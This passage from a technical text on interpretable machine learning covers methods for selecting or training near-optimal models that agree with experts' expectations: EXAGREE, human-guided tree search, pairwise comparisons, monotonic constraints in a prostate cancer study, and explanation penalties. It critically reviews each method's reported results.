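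If the expert later changes their expectation, the analyst can also score the models already on the list against the new one without training any more. Rudin and colleagues add that a list made for one objective can often be used for another. If the list contains every model whose error is below some threshold, one can often prove that it also contains every model below a certain threshold on a different objective.

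Most lists are quick to score. Scoring a million trees at a hundredth of a second each takes under three hours. When the list is too long to score in full, as with the trillion or so near-optimal trees for the COMPAS reoffending data, the analyst can score a random sample, although the best tree in the full list could score much better than any in the sample.

### How EXAGREE searches among neural networks

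It is impossible to list every equally accurate neural network, and random sampling may miss the few that an expert would accept. EXAGREE, the method of Li and colleagues, therefore adjusts a model in small steps, calculating at each step which slight change would most raise its agreement score with the expert's ranking. This is difficult because attributions are slow to compute and a slight change to the model usually leaves its ranking the same.

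The search begins with one trained reference model and samples masks that alter its inputs, each creating a different model. It keeps the masks that give a log loss (a loss that heavily penalises confident wrong predictions) at most 5% above the reference model's. It then measures permutation importance for each remaining mask, which gives a collection of masks paired with their feature attributions.

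A small neural network then learns to predict the attributions from the mask. Measuring permutation importance directly for a model with 20 features requires running all the cases again at least 20 times. The small network immediately estimates the attributions and how they would change if the mask changed slightly.

The next obstacle is sorting. Suppose that two features have attributions of 0.30 and 0.20. Their ranks are 1 and 2, and they stay 1 and 2 until the lower attribution overtakes the higher. A slight change in the right direction therefore earns no reward, and the search has nothing to follow. EXAGREE uses differentiable sorting, which replaces each all-or-nothing swap with a partial one. The share of first place that goes to feature 1 is given by a smooth curve, such as

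$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\bigl(10\,(a_1-a_2)\bigr)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two attributions. A gap of 0.10 gives feature 1 three quarters of first place and a quarter of second, so its soft rank is 1.25. If the gap grows to 0.11, the soft rank falls to about 1.23. Now every small change in an attribution changes the correlation with the expert's ranking a little.

EXAGREE runs 50 of these searches, which Li and colleagues call heads, in parallel, each with its own mask. They use several because different rankings can have the same correlation with the expert's, and because a perfect match may not exist. Extra terms in the objective encourage variety among the masks. The program keeps updating only the masks that stay within the tolerance. Since the small network's predictions are only approximate, the program ends by measuring the real attributions of the saved models and uses those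 to choose the best match.

An expert can also type a preference in ordinary language, and Google's Gemini model converts it into a ranking. In a demonstration on artificial data, the search then raised the correlation with the user's ranking from 0.49 to 0.52.

The method has an optional term for direction, which compares the sign of each attribution with the sign the expert expects. This term does not measure direction when the attributions come from permutation importance, because a negative value then means that scrambling the feature lowered the loss, not that the prediction falls as the feature rises. An expert who cares about direction needs a different attribution method or a partial dependence plot of the chosen model.

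### What EXAGREE achieved, and for whom

Li and colleagues tested the method on one artificial dataset and five real ones about income, credit and reoffending, with 7 to 23 features. They used the weights of a logistic regression trained on the same data in place of a real expert's ranking. The table gives the correlation with that ranking for the original neural network, the model EXAGREE selected, and a decision tree fitted to the same task. They measured feature importance in the first two by permutation.

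| Dataset | Original network | Selected model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Artificial data | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| COMPAS | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| German Credit | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The paper's headline gain for these networks, up to 0.43, is the selected model's lead over the average of four baselines. One baseline is a random ranking, and another is SHAP, which did badly on several datasets. The random ranking scored 0.79 on COMPAS and −0.30 on HELOC by chance, so it mostly adds noise to the comparison. The search's own contribution is the difference between the first two columns, which ranges from 0.01 to 0.19 and averages 0.08. On three of the six datasets, this difference is within the reported margin of error.

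A further test started from the logistic regression instead of the network and used the regression's own weights as the expectation. With permutation importance used throughout, the gains were between 0 and 0.12. (The paper's headline gain for this test is 0.51, again over an average that includes a random ranking, but the entries in its own table give 0.45.) Li and colleagues count these gains as improvements in both faithfulness and plausibility. However, the selected model's explanation is still compared with the weights of the original logistic regression, which is a different model, so a higher score does not show that the explanation describes the selected model more accurately.

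These results show that the search can move a model's ranking towards a target while keeping the loss within 5%, though the shift is useful on some datasets and negligible on others. They provide little evidence about matching experts, because a logistic regression learns its ranking from the same records as the network, while an expert's ranking comes from training and experience and may conflict with those records. Li and colleagues also tried random rankings as targets, whose correlation with the original model ranged from −0.30 to 0.79. They leave tests with human subjects to future work.

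They also raised the tolerance on the artificial data from 5% to 10% and 20%. This generally brought the model's top features closer to the target, but scores that also required the right sign did not always improve. In principle, a wider tolerance cannot lower the best achievable agreement, because every model that qualified before still qualifies. Where a score did not rise, either the program was not maximising that score or the search had missed a better model.

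### When no near-optimal model can match the expert

Some rankings are out of reach. Let $a_1(f)$ and $a_2(f)$ be the attributions of two features in model $f$. If

$$\max_{f\in R(\varepsilon)}a_1(f)\;<\;\min_{f\in R(\varepsilon)}a_2(f),$$

then feature 1 matters less than feature 2 in every near-optimal model, and an expert who ranks feature 1 higher cannot have a model that agrees. Li and colleagues prove this in a line, since even the largest value of one attribution is below the smallest value of the other.

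The two-feature example from earlier shows where the limit comes from. In it, $x_1$ produces the outcome, $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$ at 0.95, and the model $(1-t)x_1+t\,x_2$ has an error of $1+0.1t^2$. We measure each feature's importance by the size of its weight. At a tolerance of 1%, $t$ can be at most about 0.32 in either direction. The weight on $x_1$ is then between 0.68 and 1.32 and the weight on $x_2$ is at most 0.32 in size, so $x_1$ always ranks as more important. The two weights are equal at $t=0.5$, where the error is 1.025. Matching an expert who insists that $x_2$ matters more therefore requires a tolerance of at least 2.5%.

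The threshold stays the same if the weights no longer have to add up to one, because among all models that weight the two features equally, the one with half on each has the lowest error. It rises slightly, to 2.6%, if permutation importance replaces the weights. The correlation $\rho$ between the features has a much larger effect. In general the threshold is $(1-\rho)/2$, so with a correlation of 0.5, putting $x_2$ first would raise the error by 25%.

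Overlapping ranges do not guarantee that a reversal is possible. Suppose a set holds two models, one with attributions of 1 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2, and the other with attributions of 3 and 4. Feature 1 ranges from 1 to 3 and feature 2 from 2 to 4, so the ranges overlap, yet feature 2 ranks first in both models. A more reliable check is to search the set for the largest value of $a_1(f)-a_2(f)$. If that value is negative, no model in the set ranks feature 1 above feature 2.

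This check takes one pass through a complete list of trees, and for linear models it can be done with algebra. For a neural network, its reliability depends on how well the search covers the possible models. The ranges found in a sample are never wider than the true ranges, so a gap between them may close when someone finds a more unusual model. Simple masks limit the search further because they cannot give weight to a feature that the reference model ignores.

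Even if the check is sound and no model in the set can match the expert's order, the expert may still be right about the disease. Attributions measure how much a model's predictions depend on a recorded feature, and a model can depend little on a real cause. The hospital may record the cause so carelessly that a correlated blood test predicts better. Or the cause may hardly vary among the patients in the data, as when a clinic admits only people whose blood pressure is already high. The expert is often the best person to recognise such problems, so a failed search is a good reason to ask them how the data were collected.

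Reporting the smallest tolerance at which the expected order becomes possible is more informative than reporting only that no model in the set has that order. An expert who knows that $x_2$ can come first if error rises by 2.5% can judge whether the expectation justifies that increase. If the test data could not detect a 2.5% difference, there was little reason to exclude those models. If the required increase is 25%, the data and the expert are in serious conflict, and choosing a different model will not resolve it.

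When experts disagree with each other, one model cannot match all their rankings exactly. EXAGREE returns a separate model for each person, which could suit the materials scientist and the engineer in *Diverse Explanations from Data-driven and Domain-driven Perspectives for Machine Learning Models*, who want to learn different things about the same nanoparticles. But a hospital cannot give one patient two risk scores, so it would need a compromise, such as the model whose lowest agreement with any of its experts is as high as possible.

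### When only a person can supply the score

The discussion so far assumes a formula for measuring agreement. But experts often have to inspect a model to judge it, and nobody can inspect hundreds. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) treated human time as scarcer than computing time, so they first trained many accurate models and then carefully chose a few to show to people.

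For each of three datasets, the researchers trained 500 decision trees with randomly chosen settings and kept only those above an accuracy threshold. The threshold was 95% for data on edible and poisonous mushrooms and 80% for census data on income. They scored each tree by how quickly participants could work out its prediction when shown the tree and the values of the features it used.

To choose the next tree to test, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the score of an untested model from the scores of similar models and also reports how uncertain the estimate is. Two trees counted as similar if they gave similar importance to the same features. The next tree was the one with the lowest value of

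$$\mu(M)-\kappa\,\sigma(M)$$

where $\mu$ is the estimated response time for tree $M$, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty and $\kappa$ was 1. If one tree has an estimate of 20 seconds give or take 2, and another has 22 seconds give or take 6, the values are 18 and 16. The method picks the second tree. It looks slower, but so little is known about it that it could turn out to be much faster.

In each run, people answered eight questions about each of ten trees, 2% of the 500. The participants were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning, seven for the census data and nine for the mushrooms. Response times fell as the run went on. The search moved towards trees with few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and towards trees that used few features on the census data. The differences between trees were not statistically significant, and practice may explain part of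 the fall in response times. When one person took the same quiz ten times, the average time dropped by about two seconds, which Lage and colleagues consider small compared with the differences between trees.

Simulations gave firmer support for the search itself. The researchers replaced the participants with simple measures, such as the number of nodes in a tree, and repeated the search 100 times for each measure. Ten guided choices found better models than ten random ones. The simulations also showed that measuring the right quantity on a few cases can work better than measuring the wrong one precisely. Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones, so tree size, though easy to compute, may be a poor substitute for an expert's opinion.

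A pilot with paid online workers failed because their response times were too noisy. The average was 31.6 seconds for one tree (standard error 3.0, 33 people) and 30.9 seconds for another (standard error 2.3, 24 people). With that much noise, detecting a three-second difference would take nearly 200 people per tree. The researchers reduced the noise by having the same small group judge every tree, which is also the natural arrangement when the judges are a hospital's own doctors.

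A person can follow a short decision tree quickly and still see that it is medically absurd, so response time does not measure whether a model agrees with what an expert knows. Lage and colleagues note that the same procedure would work with other human scores, so a doctor's rating of how believable a model is could replace response time. The measure of similarity might then have to change too, since feature importance does not record the direction of a feature's effect. Comparing the heights of the models' partial dependence plots would capture that direction.

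### Searching by asking which of two models is better

Many people find it easier to say which of two models is better than to rate either one. But single comparisons are unreliable. Suppose 16 models enter a knockout contest and the best of them wins any comparison 70% of the time. Its chance of winning all four rounds is only $0.7^4$, or 24%. Taking the majority of nine separate judgments in each match raises this to 66%, but requires 135 judgments in total.

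Cao and Bayati (2024), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, reduce this cost by choosing each comparison in the light of the answers so far. Their method adjusts the weights of a model and does not pick one from a finished list. It first fits a linear model to noisy data, with a procedure that keeps only the useful features. It then takes two versions that differ in one respect and asks a person whose prediction is closer to the truth for a particular case. Their example is a manager who sees two estimates of what customers would pay for an electric car. With estimates of \$52,000 and \$41,000 the better one is easy to pick, but with \$46,000 and \$44,000 the manager may be close to guessing. In their model, the chance of a correct answer is

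$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\gamma}}$$

where $g$ is how much closer one prediction is to the truth than the other, and $\gamma$ is smaller for a more expert judge. When $g$ is three times $\gamma$ the judge is right 95% of the time, and when it is a fifth of $\gamma$, 55%.

If the judge never made mistakes, each answer would halve the range that could contain the right weight, and seven answers would locate a weight between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. Real judges make mistakes, so the method keeps a probability for each possible value and repeats a question when the answers conflict.

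The alternative is to spend the same effort on collecting more labelled cases. Cao and Bayati show that, for high precision, comparisons need fewer queries when roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{s^{\kappa}}\gtrsim\varepsilon^{\,2-2\kappa}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, $s$ is the number of useful features, and $\varepsilon$ is the precision wanted in the weights, not the tolerance of a Rashomon set. The exponent $\kappa$ (unrelated to Cohen's kappa) measures how fast the judge's accuracy falls towards chance as the two versions approach the truth. If the accuracy does not fall, $\kappa=0$ and comparisons are almost always worthwhile. In the worst case, $\kappa=1$, they are worthwhile only if the noise variance exceeds a threshold on the order of the number of features.

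They tested the idea by using 9,828 features to predict how much money projects would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They spent one model's whole budget on labelled projects. For the other, they spent 90% on labels and 10% on comparisons judged by language models from Anthropic's Claude family. The scores are $R^2$, the share of variation in the outcome that a model explains. $R^2$ is negative when a model does worse than always guessing the average.

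| Judge | Budget of 100 | Budget of 150 | Budget of 250 | Budget of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | −0.019 | 0.038 | 0.136 | 0.249 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.044 | 0.084 | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.067 | 0.102 | 0.146 | 0.212 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.143 | 0.192 |

Adding comparisons improved the model when labels were scarce but made it worse when labels were plentiful. The weakest judge, Haiku, chose correctly only 52% to 60% of the time, and its comparisons made the model much worse at the largest budget. The choice of comparisons also matters. With a simulated judge, a method that selected comparisons without regard to earlier answers did worse than labels alone at every budget.

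The results probably make comparisons look better than they are, because one comparison counted the same as a single label even though it required a verdict on each of eight projects. The simulated judge's opinions also came from a model trained on 56,818 projects, so its knowledge was sound by design. People took part only in a separate study of a counting task, which the researchers used to estimate how noisy human labels and comparisons are.

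Comparisons can correct the weight of a feature the first model kept, such as a price effect with the wrong sign, but they cannot restore a feature it dropped. Cao and Bayati therefore advise keeping doubtful features at the start. The comparison stage also does not limit the loss, so an analyst choosing within a Rashomon set has to check that the adjusted model's held-out loss is still within the tolerance.

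## Training a model to meet expert expectations from the start

Searching through finished models succeeds only if one of them happens to meet the expectation. When experts can state the expectation before training, the analyst can build it in and find the most accurate model that obeys it:

$$\min_{f\in F_C} L(f)$$

where $F_C$ contains the models in the class $F$ that satisfy the rule. If the lowest loss in $F_C$ is within the tolerance of the lowest loss in $F$, the resulting model belongs to the Rashomon set. If the gap is larger and both training runs came close to their best possible loss, no near-optimal model obeys the rule. Two training runs, one with the rule and one without, can therefore replace a search through thousands of models.

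This approach works only if the expert knows the expectation in advance, someone writes it as a rule that a program can apply to any case, and the training software for that class of model supports such rules. "Predicted risk must not fall as creatinine rises" meets the first two conditions, and common programs for boosted trees meet the third. "Creatinine should matter more than age" is harder to impose, because importance depends on the whole dataset and few programs can constrain it. A preference between two finished models calls for a search among trained models instead. Such a search is also more convenient when experts are likely to change their minds, because each new rule requires retraining.

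### Monotonic constraints in boosted trees

Under a monotonic constraint, the prediction never falls, or never rises, as one feature increases and the others stay the same. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees. If every tree obeys the constraint, the sum does too, so the program only has to enforce it within each tree.

XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, uses two checks to enforce an expected relationship. Suppose that predicted survival must not rise with PSA, a protein in the blood that tends to be higher in men with prostate cancer. Splitting the patients at a PSA of 10 would give a value of 0.80 below the split and 0.70 above it. The program accepts this split, but would reject it if the two values were reversed. It then requires all values further down the tree to be at least the midpoint, 0.75, on the low-PSA side and at most 0.75 on the high-PSA side.

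Without the second check, a later split on age could give older patients on the low-PSA side a value of 0.60. If an older patient's PSA rose from 9 to 11, their value would then rise from 0.60 to 0.70, which breaks the rule. The limit makes each tree less flexible, but later trees can compensate by splitting on age alone, which lowers the prediction for older patients at every PSA level.

The constraint holds for every combination of the other features, so it is stronger than requiring the partial dependence plot, which shows only an average, to rise or fall.

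Training under a constraint also selects by accuracy among the models that obey it. In the earlier two-feature example, the doctor rejected the weights (1.7, −0.7) but accepted (0.3, 0.7), which are no more accurate. Requiring both weights to be nonnegative also excludes the first model, but with enough data, training then returns weights close to (1, 0), which are the best possible.

### The prostate cancer study

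Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested monotonic constraints on the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients in the US National Cancer Database. The patients were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 and treated with surgery or radiotherapy. XGBoost models used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. In this dataset 74.9% were, which probably understates survival because the researchers left out patients last seen alive less than ten years after treatment but kept those known to have died in that time. They did not expect selection bias to affect the comparison between models much.

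To obtain the rules, they surveyed five clinicians. For each feature, the survey asked how an increase would affect the chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. The researchers kept the features that a majority said would always raise or always lower it, and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. Nine features remained, all of which lower the chance of survival:

- age at diagnosis
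- a score for other illnesses
- four measures of cancer stage
- the highest PSA level before treatment
- two Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the tumour's cells look

Vallon and colleagues considered a survey quicker than a literature review, and clinical experience of this kind is not always well documented. But the procedure required only a majority of the five clinicians, so an expectation could become a rule even if two of them disagreed.

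They trained one model with the nine constraints and one without on 68,345 patients, and tested both on the other 17,087. The unconstrained model's curves for tumour stage, PSA and the secondary Gleason pattern rose and fell irregularly, even in ranges with many patients, while the constrained model's curves never rose. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, so enforcing the expected behaviour did not measurably reduce accuracy.

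The researchers then repeated the comparison at 18 smaller training-set sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random samples of each size. They used small samples to simulate stronger underspecification, since more models fit a few cases equally well. The constrained models had a higher average AUC with 100 and 200 patients and performed about the same as the unconstrained ones at every larger size. If the rules are sound, they should help most when data are scarce. In a sample of 100 patients, only about 25 died within ten years, so chance can easily produce a curve that runs the wrong way, which the constraints prevent.

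Equal accuracy did not mean equal behaviour. Vallon and colleagues measured the distance between the two models in three ways. The first was the average difference between their predictions,

$$d_{\text{pred}}=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left|p_i^A-p_i^B\right|,$$

where $q$ is the number of test patients and $p_i^A$ and $p_i^B$ are the survival probabilities that the two models give patient $i$. The second was how often the models disagreed about which of two patients was more likely to survive, using pairs in which one had survived and the other had not. The third added up the differences between their SHAP values. All three distances shrank as the training set grew, then levelled off above zero. The researchers suggest that chance explains much of the distance in small samples, while the part that remains is mostly a real difference in behaviour. Comparing pairs of unconstrained models trained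 on different samples would show how much distance chance alone produces.

A further test reversed all nine rules, so that predicted survival could only rise with age, stage and the other constrained variables. Performance was significantly worse at every sample size. The original rules were therefore harmless because they agreed with the data, not because a flexible model can perform well under any rule.

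A single wrong rule could be much harder to notice. If neither weight in the two-feature example is allowed to be positive, the best model ignores both features and its error rises from 1 to 2. If the rule applies only to $x_1$, the best model uses $0.95x_2$ instead and its error is 1.10. The four measures of cancer stage also overlap, so if the rule for one were wrong, the model could similarly use another in its place.

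### Could clinicians tell the models apart?

Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model from its explanations of individual predictions. If so, clinicians' choices could one day guide training, as human ratings do for chatbots. Six clinicians each judged 36 patients, 216 in total. For each patient, they saw a bar chart from each model showing the five features with the largest SHAP values and whether each raised or lowered predicted survival. They chose the better prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Beforehand, they had watched a ten-minute video and answered ten practice questions, but they did not know how the models differed.

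The researchers chose models and patients for which differences were likely to be visible. They trained 150 pairs of models on 400 patients each and picked nine pairs from the quarter with the largest SHAP distances. Half of the test patients were a random selection, and the other half came from the top quarter by SHAP distance. A logistic regression then related the clinicians' choices to this distance:

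$$\log\frac{P(\text{constrained chosen})}{1-P(\text{constrained chosen})}=a_m+0.2947\,d$$

Here $d$ is the SHAP distance for the patient and $a_m$ is a constant for each pair of models. The coefficient had a standard error of 0.137 and a p-value of 0.031. Each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds of choosing the constrained model by about 1.34.

Overall, the clinicians showed no clear preference for the constrained model. They chose it 47.7% of the time, with a 95% interval of 41.2% to 54.2%, which is consistent with choosing at random. Their average confidence was 2.62 when they chose it and 2.65 when they chose the other. This overall rate fits the regression only if the clinicians tended to choose the unconstrained model when the charts were similar. For example, if the chance of choosing the constrained model is 48% for a typical patient, the regression gives 62% when the distance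 is two units larger and 34% when it is two units smaller. There is no obvious reason for clinicians to prefer the unconstrained model when the charts are similar, so the trend may be partly due to chance. Only one clinician judged each patient, so the study could not measure how much clinicians agreed with each other.

The charts may also have been the wrong tool. A monotonic constraint limits how the prediction changes when a feature changes. Each chart showed a patient at only one value of each feature, so a clinician could not see that predicted survival would have risen if the tumour had been at a later stage. Vallon and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP charts may not fully show how the models differ. They call the result first evidence that clinicians could provide this kind of feedback, but it is weak. Partial dependence plots would have been a fairer test, because they show the behaviour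 that the constraints changed.

### Correcting predictions where data are thin

Sales staff at a large IT services company expect the chance of winning a contract to fall as the bid price rises. Park, Megahed and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Experts' Judgment into Machine Learning Models*, found that a model with over 90% accuracy matched this expectation at ordinary prices. At high prices, where there were no similar past deals to learn from, its predictions were erratic or even rose with the price. The researchers, who did the work at IBM, left the model as it was and corrected its predictions afterwards, in four steps:

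1. A second model uses the deal's other features to estimate the price one would expect.
2. The gap $k$ between the actual and expected price measures how unusual the bid is.
3. A formula turns the gap into a weight $w=2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha k}}-\frac12\right)$, which is 0 when there is no gap and approaches 1 as the gap grows.
4. The final prediction is $w$ times the experts' estimate plus $1-w$ times the model's.

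With prices scaled from 0 to 1, the experts' estimate of the chance of winning was 1 minus the price. Suppose $\alpha$ is 5 and a deal is priced at 0.8 when the expected price is 0.4. The experts' estimate of 20% then gets a weight of 0.76. If the model predicts a 60% chance of winning, the corrected prediction is about 30%.

Park and colleagues tested this on 4,695 past deals. Closeness compares the average predictions in each price range with the experts' formula, and equals 1 when the two are identical.

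| Method | Accuracy | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' formula alone | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.930 | 0.774 |
| Corrected, expected price from linear regression | 0.920 | 0.826 |
| Corrected, expected price from a neural network | 0.862 | 0.920 |

The correction with the neural network raised closeness considerably but nearly doubled the share of wrong predictions, from 7.0% to 13.8%, which few analysts would accept as near-optimal. The linear regression version lost only one percentage point of accuracy, but its gain in closeness was smaller. The researchers prefer the neural network because it scores highest on a measure that combines accuracy and closeness. But mixing in the experts' formula moves predictions towards that formula almost by definition, and the researchers chose $\alpha$ to maximise this same measure, so a higher score does not show that the corrected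 predictions are better. Overall accuracy also does not show whether the correction helped with the unusual prices it was meant for.

In the prostate study, experts gave only a direction for each feature, and the data determined how steeply the curve fell. The IBM method needs much more, an exact number for every price, and its formula gives the most expensive bid no chance of winning. Sales staff may be right that a higher price never helps but wrong about how much it hurts. Park and colleagues do not test whether the experts' judgment is correct, and they warn that relying on a biased expert could make predictions worse. A monotonic constraint would have been a more cautious way to fix the rising curve, though it would not have shown the company how quickly the chance of winning falls at prices it had never tried.

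### Penalties on explanations

Some expectations concern a feature that must not matter at all. The simplest solution is to delete it, but this is difficult when the irrelevant part differs from case to case, such as the background of a photograph. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, therefore let people mark the irrelevant parts of each training case, and added a penalty to the loss when the model's output responds to them:

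$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if case $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of that class. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should not matter in case $n$. The derivative is the input gradient for that feature, which Teney and colleagues also used to make networks differ. The last term keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$ small.

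Ross and colleagues penalise gradients on irrelevant features but do not reward gradients on relevant ones, because even a relevant feature can have a small gradient when the model is confident. The penalty is gentler than deleting the irrelevant features, which helps if the annotations contain mistakes.

One of their tests added a small grey square to images of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images but only 55% accurate on the test images. A network trained with the square marked as irrelevant was about 96% accurate on the test images, matching a network trained on the original images. In another test, the researchers attached measurements of iris flowers to unrelated records of breast tumours. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when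 they removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they penalised a network during training for relying on those measurements, removing them made almost no difference to its accuracy.

Choosing $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out data may not work, since that data often contains the same misleading pattern, and a model that uses the pattern will score well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size. In their tests, setting $\lambda_1$ wrong by a factor of ten had little effect, but a much larger penalty reduced the network to guessing.

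#### Finding a different explanation

If nobody knows in advance which features are irrelevant, the same penalty can produce several models for an expert to compare. The procedure is:

1. Train a model without any annotations.
2. In each case, mark the features whose gradients are at least about two thirds as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the features that the new model relies on to the marks, and repeat until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

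Ross and colleagues tested this on small coloured images that a network could classify by either a rule about the corners or a rule about the top row. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. The second model used the top-row rule, and the third, with neither rule available, did no better than guessing. On the digits with grey squares, the second model recovered normal accuracy without anyone marking the square, although some later models began to use the square again.

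The procedure does not guarantee that each new model is near-optimal. In the two-feature example, the first model uses $x_1$ alone. A strong penalty on $x_1$ then produces a model that predicts $0.95x_2$, whose error is 9.75% higher. At a tolerance of 5%, the analyst would have to discard this model, even though other models within the tolerance use $x_2$.

#### Gradients that miss what the model uses

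A gradient describes only very small changes, so a network can have a gradient of zero and still depend on a feature. The grey squares had ten shades in training, one for each digit. A network's output could stay constant near each shade and change only between shades. Its gradient would be zero on every training image, and so would the penalty, but the network could still identify the digit from the shade.

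Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest gradient anywhere within a distance $r$ of the training case:

$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le r}\bigl\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\bigr\rVert$$

Here $m$ marks the irrelevant features, and multiplying by it ($\odot$) restricts the change to those features. If $r$ is large enough to reach a jump between two shades, the network's dependence on them becomes detectable. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so they approximate it by random sampling, following the slope uphill, or calculating an upper limit. They report about 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, and find that annotating 20% of the training cases was enough. *Right for Better Reasons* (2021) also criticises input gradients and instead constrains influence functions, which estimate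 how each training case affects a prediction.

#### VisFIS and a test with random annotations

A penalty can improve accuracy even if the annotations are meaningless, because it discourages complicated models in general. Earlier researchers had found exactly this when training models to answer questions about images. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, therefore compared real annotations with random ones. Their method, usually written VisFIS, adds four terms to the ordinary loss, each with its own weight:

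$$\lambda_1L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{suff}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{unc}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_5L_{\text{inv}}$$

The second term rewards correct answers when the model is given only the important objects, and the third rewards uncertainty when it is given only the unimportant ones. The fourth rewards attributions that resemble the annotations, and the fifth penalises attributions to unimportant objects. The table gives accuracy on questions like those in training ("familiar") and on questions with a different mix of types ("shifted").

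| Dataset | Questions | Ordinary training | VisFIS | Random annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | Familiar | 71.4% | 72.8% | 69.7% |
| CLEVR-XAI | Shifted | 36.8% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA | Familiar | 51.8% | 54.8% | 49.8% |
| GQA | Shifted | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT | Familiar | 37.5% | 38.8% | 37.2% |
| VQA-HAT | Shifted | 28.8% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

Real annotations improved accuracy in every row and random ones lowered it, so the gain came from the information in the annotations. People showed where they looked only in VQA-HAT, by sharpening parts of a blurred image. The other two datasets derived the important objects from known facts about each scene. None of the annotations came from specialists.

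The gains did not come from closer agreement with the annotations. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS was seven points more accurate than ordinary training on shifted questions, but the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the annotations was lower, at 0.23 instead of 0.29. Using only the alignment term raised the correlation to 0.37 but improved accuracy by less, just under five points. Ying and colleagues also found that agreement predicted correct answers when the attributions were faithful but made essentially no difference when they were unfaithful. Among the most faithful attributions, answers were right about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest.

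They also tried to predict how well each model would handle shifted questions, using only its results on familiar ones. Accuracy on familiar questions had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on shifted ones. Adding scores for whether the model used the right objects did not improve the prediction (0.85), so a model with better scores of this kind will not necessarily do better on new data.

#### Penalties when features are correlated

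A penalty on one feature can cause a model to rely more on another that carries similar information. *Logic Constraints to Feature Importances* (Picchiotti and Gori, 2021) lets users write rules such as "the importance of gender must be below $c$" and penalises the amount by which the model exceeds the limit. On a small credit dataset, this reduced the importance of gender to zero, but the model gave more weight to other features, such as the type of job. On income data, a similar rule for race left AUC almost unchanged, and changing a person's recorded race no longer affected the prediction. White and non-white people still received favourable predictions at different rates, because other features were correlated with race. Penalising those features too, in proportion to their correlation with race, reduced the difference further, but this also discourages the model from using any legitimate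 information they contain.

The problem is worse when the expert knows some of the true causes but cannot name the misleading features. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied penalties on every feature except the known causes. Such penalties can reduce the model's reliance on real causes that the expert did not list. With a penalty that favours models with few features, the model may even keep a misleading feature and drop the real cause it is correlated with.

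Hong and colleagues also claim that a ridge penalty, which adds the squared weights to the loss, always reduces the weight on a misleading feature. The two-feature example contradicts this. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 on $x_1$ and 0 on $x_2$, the misleading feature. A ridge penalty of strength 0.1 on both weights changes them to about 0.64 and 0.31, because sharing the weight between two correlated features makes the sum of squares smaller. If the expert can identify $x_2$ as misleading, a penalty on its weight alone leaves the weights at 1 and 0.

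### Missing rules and wrong rules

Training can enforce only the expectations that someone thought to state. The prostate model had 14 unconstrained features, including insurance status and the income of the patient's area, and its predictions could depend on these in ways no clinician would accept. The constraints on the other features set only the direction of each effect, so a model could satisfy them even if its prediction barely changed with tumour stage or dropped sharply between two neighbouring stages.

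A wrong rule can do more damage than a missing one, because the program enforces it even where the data clearly contradict it. Suppose a doctor says that the risk of death rises with blood pressure, thinking of patients whose pressure is normal or high. In an invented dataset, 100 patients with dangerously low pressure have a 20% risk, 900 with normal pressure have a 5% risk, and 500 with high pressure have a 15% risk. Under the rule, the model cannot predict a higher risk for the first group than for the second, so the best it can do is predict their combined average, 6.5%, for both. That is about a third of the true risk for the patients with dangerously low pressure.

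This mistake would hardly show in the overall loss. The mean squared error rises by only about 1.7%, well within a tolerance of 5%, because only one patient in 15 is affected. An analyst can catch such a mistake by comparing the constrained and unconstrained models in each range of the feature. Where they differ most, the expert can look at the actual outcomes and decide whether the unconstrained curve reflects noise or a real exception to the rule.

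## Letting experts compare and edit models themselves

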